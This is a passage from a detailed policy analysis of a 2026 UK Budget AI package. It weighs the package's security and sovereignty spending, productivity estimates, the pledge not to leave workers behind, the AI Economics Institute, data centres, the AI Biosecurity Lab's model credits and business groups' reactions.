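The Treasury's argument begins with critical infrastructure and public services, but the surveys miss many of these organisations. DSIT's researchers left out public administration, education and health. The ONS leaves out state-run health and education, energy supply, finance and insurance. The omissions matter because a hospital that considers giving an AI agent access to patient records has far more to lose than a shop that uses a chatbot to write advertisements.

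DSIT finished its interviews in May 2025 and the ONS collected its answers in June 2026, so both surveys came before most of the autumn's alarming news. A single serious attack through an AI agent in a British hospital could change the answers within a week. On this view, the spending would protect adoption by preventing a future collapse in confidence, and a survey of present obstacles would not detect that benefit.

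Security spending is most likely to increase the use of AI agents. DSIT found that only 7% of firms using AI in 2025 used agents, but about a third of the firms that used or planned to use them reported significant barriers, more than for any other kind of AI in the survey. An agent needs permission to act in a firm's email, accounts or customer database, so a security failure can do more damage than an error in AI-written text. If firms adopt mostly agents next, security will matter more than it did when most firms were using AI to write text.

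The weakest step in the Treasury's argument is still the one from investors' confidence to adoption. DSIT found that 65% of the firms using or planning to use AI intended to invest in off-the-shelf applications over the following year, and only 22% in bespoke systems. Most British adopters can therefore buy what they need whether or not anyone builds it in Britain. Investors' confidence may be good for British AI companies and the jobs they create, but it is an indirect way to get other businesses, such as builders, to try AI for tasks like invoicing.

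### How much growth would follow?

The Treasury gave no figure for growth in the two sentences about security. Under Reeves, it had used one from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that does economic research. She told the summit in June that AI could raise the UK's productivity growth by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points over ten years, worth up to £140bn in extra output by 2035. The government's paper of the same week gives the same percentage-point range, but puts the extra output at £55bn to £140bn by 2030.

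The two dates cannot both be right. The percentages are annual, so ten years at 1.3 points would leave output about 14% higher, or more than £400bn in an economy of roughly £3tn. Five years at 0.4 points gives about £60bn, close to the paper's lower figure. The intended date therefore appears to be 2030, although £140bn is still less than five years at 1.3 points would give.

The OECD's economists built the estimate from three main quantities: how much of the economy's work AI can help with, how much more productive it makes that work, and how many firms will use it. They then adjusted for how industries buy from one another. Suppose, for illustration, that AI can help with 40% of work, makes that work 30% more productive, and reaches 40% of firms within ten years. Multiplying the three gives a productivity gain of 4.8% over the decade, or just under half a point a year. If it reached 80%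 of firms, the gain would double.

The OECD assumed adoption when it calculated growth, so its estimate supports the claim that adoption brings growth but cannot show that security brings adoption. The other two quantities are also uncertain. BCG's *The UK’s £1 trillion AI opportunity methodology* notes that the OECD scored work as either exposed to AI or not. BCG used a different measure and reached a lower range for the UK, 0.3 to 0.8 points a year.

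The Treasury could have used the same arithmetic to make a better defence than the one it gave. If the package raised adoption in the example from 40% of firms to 42%, output would end the decade about 0.24% higher, or roughly £7bn a year. That is ten times the cost of the package, so even a small effect on adoption would repay the money. But the same calculation applies to training, or to advisers who help firms find a use for AI, and firms name those needs far more often than security. To justify security spending as a way to increase adoption, the Treasury would have to show that it persuades more firms per pound than these alternatives do. It could also defend the spending simply as protection, without relying on the adoption figures.

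Evidence from firms that already use AI suggests that growth may take time. Three quarters of them told DSIT's researchers that their workforce had become more productive, but 77% had seen no change in revenue and only 12% an increase. Most firms that have adopted AI also make limited use of it. The ONS found that they used about 1.6 kinds of AI on average in June 2026, up from 1.4 in late 2023, and that only a tenth of these firms called their use extensive. In its June paper, the government similarly argued that the real gains come from redesigning how a business works.

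Official hopes have varied considerably. Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI-fuelled industrial strategy* reported that in January 2025 ministers preferred an International Monetary Fund estimate of up to 1.5 percentage points a year if the country fully embraced AI. Oliver Wyman's *How UK businesses can scale AI and boost productivity*, which introduces a report written with the CBI, suggests a gain of 2% to 5% of GDP over five to ten years.

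The OBR, the official forecaster, has been more careful. In November 2025 it said that AI could raise productivity growth by as much as 0.8 points within ten years, according to Bloomberg's *AI May Help Britain’s Economy, But Not Soon Enough for Labour* (2025). The OBR called the effect highly uncertain and expected most of it in the second half of that decade. The 0.8 figure is a maximum and differs from the amount in the OBR's central forecast, and there is no sign so far that the OBR credited the October package with any extra growth. Healey had to meet his fiscal rules by the third year of the forecast, and on the OBR's timing most of the gain from AI would come too late to help him.

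## What does the pledge not to "leave workers behind" amount to?

If AI raises productivity as the Treasury hopes, some firms will do the same work with fewer people. Healey addressed this risk in one sentence on 24 October, promising that his "distinctively British approach to AI" would not leave workers behind. The same sentence also covered the national interest and the spread of AI's gains across the country.

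"Leave behind" is vague. It could mean that nobody loses a job to AI, which no government can promise. It could also mean that people who lose their jobs get money and help to find new ones, or that wages rise along with profits. HM Treasury came closest to defining it in its line on research, where it wrote that £10m a year would leave the government "best placed to help people into jobs in future". This commits the government to being well prepared, but not to any particular form of help.

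Narayan had gone further on 12 October. He recalled the Industrial Revolution, whose benefits "were not shared fairly and widely", and said he could not promise to stop change but did promise that "we will never leave working people to bear the cost of this change". Taken literally, that promise would be expensive to keep, because the cost of losing a job is mostly lost pay. The achievements he listed soon afterwards were unrelated to jobs: a ban on using AI to make intimate images of people without their consent, and a social media ban for under-16s.

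Neither minister explained what was distinctively British about the approach. On jobs, the best candidate is the AI Economics Institute, which the UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026) describes as the first government-backed institute of its kind in the world.

### Barclays

The bank Barclays announced about 5,000 job cuts on Thursday 22 October, two days before Healey's statement. Euronews' *Barclays to cut 5,000 jobs as it turns to AI* (2026) attributed the cuts to a drive for efficiency. Koopman's *Healey vows AI will not 'leave workers behind' in £600m Budget package* (2026) presented the pledge alongside that news and Narayan's warning. The cuts made the pledge timely but probably didn't prompt it, because Narayan had made his promise ten days before the Barclays announcement and ministers had launched the institute in June.

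Even the bank's own account leaves it unclear how far AI caused the cuts. *Barclays Cuts 5,000 Jobs as Executives Cite AI Gains* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of a Guardian report, quotes two executives who placed different emphasis on AI. Anna Cross, the chief financial officer, said that about 60% of the measures concerned support functions, "including fewer developers, as AI makes our people more productive". The chief executive, CS Venkatakrishnan, credited most of the efficiency gains so far to investment in technology and simpler processes, and called AI the "icing on the cake". He gave no number when asked how many of the cuts AI had directly caused.

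Sharon Graham, general secretary of the union Unite, rejected the explanation. She said Barclays was "using AI as an excuse" to discard its staff, and that employers should concentrate on "upgrading employees". Her suspicion is reasonable. Barclays wants to save more than £1.1bn in 2027, it had already cut 1,000 jobs this year, and its quarterly pre-tax profit had just risen by 12%. A bank in that position has reasons to cut costs with or without AI, and saying that AI made it more efficient sounds better to investors than saying it had too many staff. But Cross's remark about developers is specific and concerns work that AI now does well, so both explanations can be partly true.

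The dispute matters for policy because a government that wants to help only people displaced by AI would have to settle it for every employer.

### How large is the problem?

The 5,000 jobs are about 5% of Barclays' worldwide staff of 93,000. Even if all were in Britain, they would be about one in 7,000 jobs in a workforce of some 34 million. One bank's announcement is weak evidence of the national total, and research on that total is limited.

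According to the AI Economics Institute's prospectus (2026), most current estimates of AI's effect on jobs measure "exposure". Researchers list the tasks in an occupation and judge which ones AI might be able to perform. A payroll clerk would score high and a roofer low. The score does not show whether the clerk's employer has bought the software, or whether the clerk has been replaced or now handles twice as many payslips. The institute adds that there is still limited evidence of AI's effect on productivity, in single firms or in the whole economy, and that economic models give very different answers depending on untested assumptions.

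ONS survey figures for June 2026 imply that only about 3.5% of firms with ten or more employees use AI extensively, which suggests that AI has not yet replaced workers on a large scale. This is weak evidence, though, because those firms may include a few very large employers, and one bank can employ as many people as thousands of small businesses.

The government's 2025 telephone survey suggests AI may be putting pressure on jobs, because most firms using it reported a more productive workforce but no change in revenue. If workers produce more but the firm sells no more, the gain must go into better work, lighter workloads or a smaller wage bill. The survey cannot show which, and it relies on managers' impressions rather than payroll records.

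Announced redundancies also show only part of the effect. A firm can shrink its support staff without dismissing anyone by not replacing people who leave, so school-leavers find fewer vacancies. For young people, this may matter more than cuts like those at Barclays.

The Economics Observatory's *Is the UK economy well placed to benefit from artificial intelligence?* lists three features that may help the UK get more productivity growth from AI than other advanced economies. One is a set of labour market conditions that "raise the returns to replacing human labour with machines". That can fairly be counted as an advantage for productivity, but the workers being replaced will not see it as one. Another is the country's reliance on services, which Liz Kendall, the former technology secretary, also treats as a source of exposure to AI. In *Prepare or decline* (2026), she nevertheless credits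 business investment in technology and AI with helping growth to beat expectations.

Forecasts for the coming years differ widely. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026) discusses scenarios from the AI company Anthropic in which annual growth ranges from 2.4% to 15.4%. In the most extreme scenario, unemployment is 12% overall and 18% among "cognitive" workers. These are not forecasts for Britain, but for scale, 12% unemployment in a British labour force of about 36 million would put more than four million people out of work.

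The same article criticises economists for almost always studying what AI does for productivity and seldom asking what people will want from it. That demand directly affects jobs. Suppose AI halves the labour needed to draft a contract. The law firm will need as many people as before if clients then want twice as many contracts, but half the drafting work will disappear if they want the same number. Exposure scores are the same in both cases because they describe the task and not customer demand.

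### What workers get from the package

A government can help workers with information about what is happening to jobs, training for a changed or different job, or income while they look for work. The package pays for a good deal of the information and some of the training, but none of its priced measures provides income support.

The £10m a year pays for knowledge, as does the AI Economics Institute's £23m over three years. Koopman calls the £23m "additional", which implies that the institute already had a budget.

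The £30m for local AI partnerships is the main offer of training to ordinary workers, although Ingham reports that it will also support local businesses, including small ones. The published descriptions don't give separate figures for training and business support. "AI skills" usually means learning to use AI at work, which helps a bookkeeper whose firm is adopting new software more than one whose firm no longer needs bookkeepers.

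On 3 November the Cabinet Office's *Care workers, women returning to employment and builders* (2026) announced just over £800,000 for a scheme in Barnsley, South Yorkshire, made up of four projects teaching practical AI skills. The £30m would pay for about 37 schemes of that size. If it were all spent on short courses instead, and these cost £500 a person, it would train 60,000 people, or fewer than one worker in 500.

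HM Treasury promised that the new centres in Edinburgh and Manchester would create jobs and "new routes to training and skills", but the training is for chip designers and the government's own cyber and AI experts. A few people leaving a bank's technology department might move into this work, but most people in its support offices won't.

The share of the package that goes to workers depends on which spending is counted. The table leaves out the Manchester centre, which has no published budget. It counts the £10m a year for three years, to match the institute's funding period, and adds the resulting £30m to the fixed sums in each total.

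| | Research only | Research, training and local partnerships |
|---|---|---|
| Research on AI and jobs, three years at £10m | £30m | £30m |
| AI Economics Institute | £23m | £23m |
| Local AI partnerships | – | £30m |
| Chip design academy | – | £18m |
| **Total for workers** | **£53m** | **£101m** |
| Share of the 24 October measures (£621m + £30m = £651m) | 8.1% | 15.5% |
| Share after the Budget-day additions (£685m + £30m = £715m) | 7.4% | 14.1% |

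Both counts are generous. The broad one includes all the money for local partnerships, some of which is for businesses, and an academy that few displaced workers will attend. In both, the £10m a year is additional to the institute's £23m, which is likely but not certain. If the £10m a year includes the £23m, the research comes to £30m, or 4.3% of a total of £692m. Even if the two sums are separate, the security measures from both days, at £479m, cost about nine times as much as the research on jobs.

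A small share of the spending does not by itself prove neglect, because research costs less than laboratories and cyber defences. The two research lines come to about £17.7m a year. That would pay for more than 170 economists if each cost £100,000 a year with overheads, which is a substantial programme for this subject. The pledge looks thin because of the measures missing alongside the research.

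The pledge also looks larger in the Treasury's release than in the table. HM Treasury follows its paragraph on AI replacing jobs with the claim that the investment "helps protect against those risks", but the examples it then gives are chip design and cyber defences. These may protect the country from hackers and foreign suppliers, but they would not stop a chatbot from replacing a call centre worker.

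### The AI Economics Institute

Reeves and Kendall launched the institute on 8 June as a joint body of the Treasury and the science and technology department. It is to study productivity, jobs, and whether the gains from AI reach different regions, income groups and generations. It took over the department's Future of Work Unit and that unit's contacts with trade unions. Its chair is Simon Johnson, a Nobel Prize-winning economist at MIT and former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund.

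The institute plans to collect data and study what is happening now, including changes in tasks and wages, movement between jobs, and the conditions for what the prospectus calls "pro-worker AI". It also plans to build models and scenarios of what might happen over the short, medium and long term. Officials across government will get dashboards that track AI adoption and its effects by region, sector and demographic group. The institute intends to publish only "selected analysis", so workers and their unions may not see everything that ministers see.

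The institute could have much better data than researchers have now. More than 20 large companies, including BT, Accenture and EDF, have agreed to share information on how they use AI and support their staff. LinkedIn supplies data on skills and job moves, and the institute is exploring what it can get from the tax authority and the ONS. With access to payroll records, a researcher could compare hiring and wages at firms that adopted AI on a known date with those at similar firms that had not yet adopted it, and follow the people who left into their next jobs. That would do much to settle arguments like the one between Barclays and Unite.

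However, the companies that volunteer may not be typical. A firm proud of how it retrains people has more reason to share its records than one quietly cutting a department's jobs. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft have also promised close collaboration. They know how people use their models, but each sees only its own customers, and all four benefit if the findings are reassuring.

The AI Economics Institute was still recruiting its director in the summer. The advert, which offered a salary of £105,000 to £162,500, closed on 3 August. The new director would have to recruit the first staff, most of them outside London, and complete the business case and pay arrangements. The advert refers to a chief economist only "once appointed", so that post was also unfilled when it was written. By the closing date, Burnham had abolished the science and technology department, one of the institute's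 two parent bodies and the one running the recruitment.

The institute is "not a policy-setting body", according to both founding documents, and its budget is mainly classified as research and development. It could tell ministers if AI were pushing clerical workers in Leeds into worse-paid jobs, but it could not pay those workers anything.

### Should research come before policy?

The best argument for starting with research is that badly informed help can do harm. A few years ago, teaching people to write software would have looked like a safe way to prepare them for AI, but Cross named developers among the jobs Barclays now needs fewer of. A large training programme based on exposure scores could repeat that mistake with other occupations. Forecasts range from modest change to mass unemployment, so a government could also spend billions preparing for a crisis that never comes, or prepare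 far too little. Good data would reduce both risks for less than £20m a year.

The government can also point to policies outside the package. In June, ministers had already set aside more than £200m, which Computer Weekly's *UK government pumps £200m into AI skills and adoption* (2026) describes as a fund to train businesses and help them adopt AI. Existing law also gives employees with two years' service a statutory redundancy payment and requires employers to consult staff before large redundancies. Those rights apply whatever caused the job cuts.

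That last fact also weakens the argument for waiting. Someone who loses a job at Barclays has the same bills whether AI caused 5% of the cuts or 95%. Research can help ministers choose training courses, but they don't need it to decide whether redundancy pay is too low, or whether unemployment benefits, which are far below most salaries, give people enough time to retrain. Those decisions depend on how much of the risk the country wants to share, and Healey could have made them in October. He may have thought higher payments unaffordable, which would be a respectable reason, but a different one from lack of evidence.

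Many economists think governments should act before the evidence is complete. In July, *More than 200 economists call for urgent AI workforce policies* (Wilson, 2026) reported their appeal under the line "We cannot improvise our strategy and institutions in the middle of the transformation". Healey could answer that the AI Economics Institute is the kind of institution they want. But the factory inspectors of 1833, Narayan's own example, enforced limits on children's work that Parliament had already set, whereas nobody has yet written the rules or set aside the money needed to act on the institute's findings.

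Ministers could do both by deciding in advance what would trigger help. For example, they might commit to extra retraining money in any region where the institute finds that displaced workers are still out of work after six months. The research would then lead to action without further debate, and the Treasury would pay only where workers needed the help.

Unions did not judge the Budget by its AI pledge. Mahmood (2026) reports in *How Labour MPs and unions reacted to the budget* that Healey called it a "budget for working people". In Green's round-up, unions welcomed measures to ease the cost of living, but that does not endorse the plans for AI and jobs. Graham's complaint about Barclays is more telling, because she wanted employers to invest in their staff, and the package places no new duty on them to do so.

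On 30 November, a month after the Budget, Kendall wrote that winning for Britain on AI required making it a top priority for government, and added, "This has not been the case so far." Her criticism covers her own time in office as well as Healey's first months. She wants Burnham to correct this in his ten-year plan and the 2027 spending review. A study that follows displaced workers for a year would have to start almost immediately to inform that review.

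## How does the promise of less reliance on foreign technology fit the plans?

Koopman reported that Healey argued in his Budget speech that the "necessary role for the state" was clearest in AI, and promised an approach built on security and sovereignty. Sovereignty here roughly means that Britain should depend less on other countries for its AI.

The Treasury had already promised less reliance on foreign technology on 24 October, but the strength of the promise varied widely. Near the top of its release, HM Treasury wrote that the investment "cuts UK dependence on other countries", which would be true even if dependence fell by one per cent. Narayan said only that the UK would not rely "entirely" on overseas technology. Further down, the Treasury wrote that its support for British firms would "make sure the UK isn't reliant on technologies developed elsewhere". The promise to cut dependence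 is the one worth testing, because nothing in the package could end that dependence. Britain doesn't manufacture the advanced chips that AI runs on, and no British-owned company makes a model to rival the best American ones.

Healey had a good economic reason to give the state a role. A bank that picks an American cloud company weighs its own risk of an outage, and may rightly decide that the risk is small. But it has no reason to consider the wider harm if its rivals and the courts use the same company and all of them stop working at once, so only a government is likely to take that harm into account.

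### What sovereignty could mean

Sovereignty can mean ownership, control of data and computing power, or a choice of suppliers. For a hospital that uses AI to read scans, ownership means that a British company makes the software, so the profits and the decisions about what to build next stay in the country, at least until a foreign buyer takes over the company. Control means that the scans and the computers that process them are in Britain, where British law and British police can reach them, whoever wrote the software. Choice means that the hospital can move to another supplier within weeks if its current one raises its prices or goes offline, even if all the suppliers are foreign.

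The hospital can have any of these without the others. Choice may need only a well-written contract and some duplicated work, while a data centre costs hundreds of millions of pounds and a company able to compete with the leading model makers costs far more.

The UK government's *Delivering AI Growth Zones*, a paper on data centres, is the closest ministers have come to defining this promise. It describes the approach as "pragmatic not isolationist", meaning that allies can host some of the computing while Britain keeps the ability to act independently "where it matters most". This is sensible, but it leaves open where that is, and the October measures suggest several answers.

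### Shares and contracts

The Sovereign AI Fund, which buys shares in young British AI companies, is the clearest attempt at ownership. Ingham reported that the fund will extend to robotics and other "physical and industrial AI". This is a reasonable bet because no company yet leads in robots the way a few American companies lead in language models, and robotics start-ups can learn from Britain's existing factories. But China is a formidable competitor and already installs more than half of the world's new industrial robots.

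In November, for example, the fund and a second state fund joined a $70m investment round that valued the defence start-up Agon at $450m, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund* (2026). Agon is building a "virtual battlefield" in which armed forces can train and test AI systems more cheaply than in the field. The whole round bought at most about 16% of the company, and private investors, including Lux Capital of New York, took part of that. The state is therefore a small shareholder and could not block a sale by voting its shares. Ministers can stop a foreign takeover under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, but they would have that power even if the state owned no shares.

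The state's money may still keep a company in Britain that would otherwise have moved to California, where its investors are. But Agon's founders talk more about European sovereignty than British sovereignty. They want to build systems "in Europe, for Europe", and they have a second office in Berlin. European self-reliance is probably the more realistic aim for a defence company with customers in allied countries.

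The Cabinet Office also wrote that the Budget had given the fund an additional £140m, while the Treasury's figure was £60m. The Cabinet Office was probably including two neighbouring items, since the fund's £60m, the procurement scheme's £60m and the chip academy's £18m add up to £138m, which rounds to £140m. An unreported £80m for the fund is less likely, because Koopman's article on Budget day still gave £60m. If the Cabinet Office did combine the three items, the procurement money is probably new too, and there is much less reason to think it was part of the £100m scheme launched in August.

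The procurement scheme helps with both ownership and choice. Small firms often lose public contracts because they lack the turnover, cash reserves or track record of larger ones, as the UK government acknowledged when it opened the competitions. A first contract gives them a track record and gives departments another supplier. Winners keep their intellectual property, which attracts founders but also lets a foreign buyer acquire whatever the state paid them to develop.

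One of the August competitions shows how loosely ministers use the word "sovereign". The Ministry of Defence wants firms to connect its data securely with "frontier AI capabilities", and the government lists this as support for sovereign national security capabilities. The most capable models that Western armed forces can buy are American, so the ministry would still depend on an American company for the model, even though a British firm would own the connection.

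### Chips

The £18m UK Advanced Chip Design Academy is the smallest of the sovereignty measures. Chip designers work out how a chip's circuits are arranged, and a different company then manufactures the chip. For the most advanced chips, that company is usually in Taiwan. Britain is strong in design. The best example is Arm, the Cambridge company whose designs are used in most of the world's smartphones, although the Japanese group SoftBank owns most of it.

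Graphcore, another British chip company, shows how expensive it is to compete with Nvidia. The Bristol firm raised about $700m to build rival AI chips, failed to win enough customers, and sold itself to SoftBank in 2024. The Sovereign AI Fund has close to that amount for all its investments.

Training more designers is useful, and £18m can pay for a good deal of it, but the designers will work for whoever hires them. The academy also adds to a much larger effort. Computer Weekly's *Starmer announces sovereign compute strategy amid £1.1bn chip investment* (2026) reports that in June Starmer announced a strategy for sovereign computing power, along with £1.1bn for the chip industry. The October money for chips adds less than 2% to that sum. In SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government’s AI Sovereignty Plan*, experts saw the £1.1bn plan as a move from abstract policy towards practical national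 control of critical digital resources.

### Keeping data in Britain

The Budget-day agreement on data centres concerns control over AI infrastructure. HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026) argues that as AI becomes part of the NHS, defence and other critical services, Britain "cannot rely entirely on infrastructure located overseas". It estimates that the country needs 6 gigawatts of AI data centre capacity by 2030. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large power station.

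Under the covenant, developers of "strategic" data centres receive extra help in exchange for meeting a set of tests. They must cover the energy costs they create, invest in the surrounding area under a plan agreed with local people, meet environmental standards, create lasting jobs and strengthen national security. They should also favour British suppliers and contribute to the development of British AI hardware. Ministers encourage all other data centres to meet the same tests but do not require it. According to Koopman (2026), in *Healey’s grid pledge faces test as data centre pipeline stalls*, the help includes priority access to the electricity grid and, in exceptional cases, permission to generate power on site until the connection is ready. The government made the fairly modest claim that the measures would "help keep more of the benefits of AI in Britain", as quoted by Woollacott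 (2026), in *Data Centre Covenant*.

Healey was blunter in an interview with *The Times* two weeks later. *John Healey says "we have to develop more data centres"* (Jarvis, 2026) quotes him as saying of NHS health data used with AI, "I want that data in Britain, not in data centres abroad." He said much the same of AI used for security. This time he did not use the word "entirely". Healey also wanted to avoid the "free-for-all" of the United States, which had provoked a backlash there, according to *Healey keen for more UK data centres* (Corbett, 2026).

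Keeping data on machines in Britain means that a foreign government can't seize them, a damaged undersea cable can't cut hospitals off from them, and Britain will have some computing power within its borders if there is a worldwide shortage. But location gives less control than it seems to if a foreign company operates the machines. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with a warrant can require American companies to hand over data they control, wherever they store it. A fault in an American company's software can also stop its data centres in Britain as easily as those in America.

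Foreign companies will probably be involved in much of the new capacity. For example, the British company Ark is spending £807m to expand its Longcross Park campus, which supports the AI cloud company Nebius, according to the UK government's *Britain powers ahead on AI with billions of pounds of new investment*. Ark owns the building, but Nebius, which is based in Amsterdam, rents out the computing power, almost certainly on American-designed chips.

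A foreign partner can also withdraw. In November 2025 the government was celebrating Microsoft's plan to build the UK's largest supercomputer with the British start-up Nscale, according to PublicTechnology's *Budget 2025* (2025). By October 2026 Microsoft had withdrawn from a major AI data centre it had planned with Nscale in Essex, apparently the same project, after delays in getting power threatened the timetable. Faster grid connections might have kept Microsoft there, so the covenant addresses a real cause of failure.

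Weak demand may be another cause. The research group Science Works found that only 13% of Britain's planned data centre capacity was under construction, and that more than two fifths had no announced tenant. Will Stone, who contributed to the analysis, told Koopman that "demand for UK compute might be low too". Healey's preference for British data centres could matter more for demand than the covenant. If the NHS and the security services had to process their AI data in Britain, they would become the tenants that some of these projects lack. So far, he has not made this a requirement.

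### The laboratory and its American suppliers

The AI Biosecurity Lab is the hardest measure to reconcile with the promise. The Cabinet Office lists what companies will provide on top of the government's £100m:

- OpenAI: £100m in computing power and model credits, and "trusted access" to its most capable relevant models through its Rosalind Biodefense programme.
- Anthropic: up to £100m in model credits, trusted access and dedicated technical support.
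- Google DeepMind: research collaborations. It "will look to provide" trusted access to its Gemini models and specialised science models.
- Basecamp Research, a London company that applies AI to biology: its models and technical expertise.

Basecamp is the only British-owned company among the four. DeepMind is based in London and has British founders, but they sold it to Google in 2014, long before a Sovereign AI Fund could have offered them an alternative.

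Model credits are a prepaid balance from which the company deducts each job at its own prices. The company's only cost is running the chips, which is normally less than the price it charges. Suppose Anthropic charges £100 for work that costs it £40 in chips and electricity. A gift of £100m in credits then costs it £40m if the lab uses them all, and less if it doesn't. In return the company gets demanding expert users, early knowledge of what biologists need, a government's goodwill and a likely paying customer later.

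The credits are worth as much to the lab as it would otherwise have spent on the same computing and model use. If it would have spent £30m, the credits save it £30m, whatever their face value, and it can't use the rest to pay a virologist or buy a freezer. The Cabinet Office therefore overstates the lab's resources when it adds the companies' £200m to the government's £100m.

Trusted access may be the more valuable part of the offer. AI companies restrict their models' help with dangerous biology, so a scientist working on a vaccine against a lethal virus may be refused help by the ordinary version. Approved users get fewer refusals. The government could not buy that permission from anyone else, and the company that grants it can withdraw it. The lab could, however, use OpenAI's computing power to train its own models and keep them after the support ends.

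HM Treasury called the credits "a vote of confidence" in Britain's AI talent and its leading role against biological threats. This is partly true, since the companies could have made the offer elsewhere, but cash would have been stronger evidence of confidence. Both companies also stand to gain, because better defences against biological attack make it less likely that someone will use their models to cause a disaster.

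The lab will be vulnerable when the credits run out. Replacing the £200m of support at list prices would cost twice the government's entire contribution. By then the lab's scientists will have built their methods around particular models, and they would have to test everything again if they changed supplier. There is also a political risk, since the Trump administration has previously blocked foreign testing bodies. Having three large model makers as partners protects the lab if one of them raises prices or has an outage, but not against US government action, because all three are American-owned.

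The lab's scientific advisory committee, with members from universities, industry and charities, will advise the lab but not run it. The Cabinet Office has not yet explained who will appoint the lab's leaders, who will own a drug that its scientists discover with donated credits, or how the lab will handle a conflict of interest. The lab's remit includes biological risks that advances in AI make possible, so it may have to report that a supplier's model is dangerous while relying on that supplier for most of its computing.

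In an outbreak, finding a treatment quickly matters much more than the nationality of the model used to find it, and the lab would be less effective if it used only British models. Healey presented security and sovereignty as parts of one approach, but here the government gave up some sovereignty to get more security. That was probably the right choice, though it is hard to reconcile with the release's claim that the whole investment cuts dependence on other countries.

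### The warning of 26 October

Two days after the Treasury's announcement, UKAI, a trade body representing more than 270 AI businesses, urged Healey to put substantial funding into a national strategy for sovereign AI. In the City AM article *Tech bosses warn chancellor UK risks surrendering to foreign AI giants*, Koopman (2026) reports that UKAI's chief executive, Tim Flagg, welcomed the Sovereign AI Fund and the government's plans for AI and hardware but complained that "nothing joins them together". Flagg warned that without a strategy, Britain could become a "vassal state" dependent on the countries that control its AI infrastructure.

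UKAI pointed to a recent Google Cloud outage that affected banks, businesses and courts. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point made a similar complaint in *'Britain risks becoming a vassal state' without bold AI sovereignty plans* (Woollacott, 2026). She called piecemeal funding announcements "tactical at best" and wanted the strategy written into the defence budget. Check Point is an Israeli company, an example of how international the British market already is.

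UKAI's members would receive some of the money it asked for, so it has a financial interest in raising the alarm. But the government's own advisers had reached a similar view a week earlier. *Council for Science and Technology urges UK AI sovereignty plan* (Daws, 2026) reported that the council, which advises the prime minister, had called for an AI sovereignty plan and warned that Britain could otherwise become a "high-value AI customer".

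There is no known direct reply from the Treasury to UKAI. Healey's speech on 28 October took up the word "sovereignty", and the covenant dealt with computing infrastructure, one of the dependences UKAI had named, along with AI models and the services built on them. A strategy, which would cost very little to write compared with anything in the package, would have to specify which of these Britain intends to own, which it only wants to host, and where it will settle for being able to switch suppliers.

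### What the money can buy

The sums limit the answer. The table sets public money beside private investment and the price of one leading company.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| UK Advanced Chip Design Academy | £18m |
| October addition to the Sovereign AI Fund | £60m |
| Sovereign AI Fund, including that addition | £560m |
| Ark's expansion of one data centre campus | £807m |
| Public money for AI infrastructure, rest of the decade | £2bn |
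| American technology firms' pledges under the 2025 UK–US agreement | over £31bn |
| Amazon's planned investment in the UK | £40bn |
| Value of OpenAI, October 2026 | about £960bn |

The £31bn figure comes from the UK government's announcement of the agreement, and the figures for Ark and Amazon come from its June round-up. These are pledges rather than money already spent, and Amazon's total includes warehouses. The $1.25tn value of OpenAI, at $1.30 to the pound, comes from a headline that Business Matters ran alongside Ingham's article. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta each spend more than $100bn a year worldwide, mainly on data centres and chips. At that rate, each company spends the equivalent of the whole October package in about three days.

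Britain cannot spend enough to compete in that contest. If the Sovereign AI Fund spent all its money on OpenAI shares, it would own about 0.06% of the company. Public money cannot cover the data centres either. A gigawatt of AI capacity, including chips, costs very roughly £30bn, so 6 gigawatts would cost about £180bn, ninety times the public money set aside for AI infrastructure. This is why the covenant offers developers grid connections and relies on them to provide the capital.

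The same fund would go much further with companies the size of Agon. It could pay for ten $70m rounds in full, or take small stakes in dozens of companies. That is enough to matter in defence software, robotics or biology, where a specialised firm can lead without spending billions on a general model.

Keeping a choice of suppliers would cost even less, and the package does the least about it. The managers of the NERV Centre and the National Cyber Shield could require from the start that their AI tools work with models from at least two companies, and keep a model they can run on their own machines in case both withdraw. Departments could write similar terms into ordinary contracts. Narayan pointed out in August that the state spends billions of pounds a year on products and services, so even as a "high-value AI customer" Britain would have some bargaining power if it could credibly threaten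 to switch suppliers.

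## How did the CBI, techUK and technology companies respond?

The CBI's main requests before the Budget were about business costs. Its *Autumn Budget analysis 2026* lists three: take "legacy policy costs" off business electricity bills, raise the threshold for employer national insurance "to support entry level jobs", and move towards "meaningful business rates reform". Legacy policy costs are charges that fund older schemes, mostly subsidies once promised to wind and solar farms. Employer national insurance is a payroll tax of 15% on each worker's pay above £5,000 a year, and business rates are a tax on commercial property.

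These requests were far larger than the AI package. Raising the national insurance threshold by £1,000 would save an employer £150 a year per worker and cost the Treasury very roughly £4bn every year, more than five times the whole package.

The national insurance request is also relevant to the pledge to workers. A firm pays £2,550 a year in national insurance for a trainee on £22,000. Returning the threshold to £9,100, where it stood until April 2025, would cut that by £615. Few firms would choose a trainee over software for that sum alone, but it would make trainees cheaper to employ, which no measure in the AI package does.

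Healey partly addressed electricity costs and business rates. Electricity bills will fall by 25% from April for 10,000 industrial firms (Jones, 2026, *Healey cuts electricity bills by a quarter for 10,000 industrial firms*). Britain has about 1.4 million employers, so fewer than one in a hundred will benefit. Healey also widened business rates relief for small shops and hospitality firms (Ingham, 2026, *Healey extends energy VAT cut and raises bank surcharge in Budget*). This spares some firms the tax but doesn't reform it. He also raised the minimum and living wages by 3.9%, which makes entry-level staff more expensive to hire.

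AI is absent from the campaign summary at the top of the CBI's analysis. The CBI has written a report with Oliver Wyman on how firms can use more AI, but members with electricity bills to pay in April have a more urgent problem than the testing of advanced models. The CBI framed its campaign around costs rather than security, skills or support for British companies.

In mid-October the CBI asked Healey to give firms "breathing space", according to *Healey warned 'indecision and delay have a cost' ahead of Budget* (Alencar and Koopman, 2026). Two weeks later the Treasury used the same phrase as half of its Budget slogan. The other half was "hope for the future", which covered the AI package, while the CBI's requests mostly fell under "breathing space".

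The CBI was still pressing for specifics a month later. Its chief executive, Rain Newton-Smith, called for decisions and detail in the 2027 spending review in her speech at the CBI's annual conference (Young, 2026, *CBI chief calls for action, not "ten more years of promises"*). The AI package would also benefit from decisions and detail, because most of its sums still have no annual budget.

### Did the Budget give businesses confidence?

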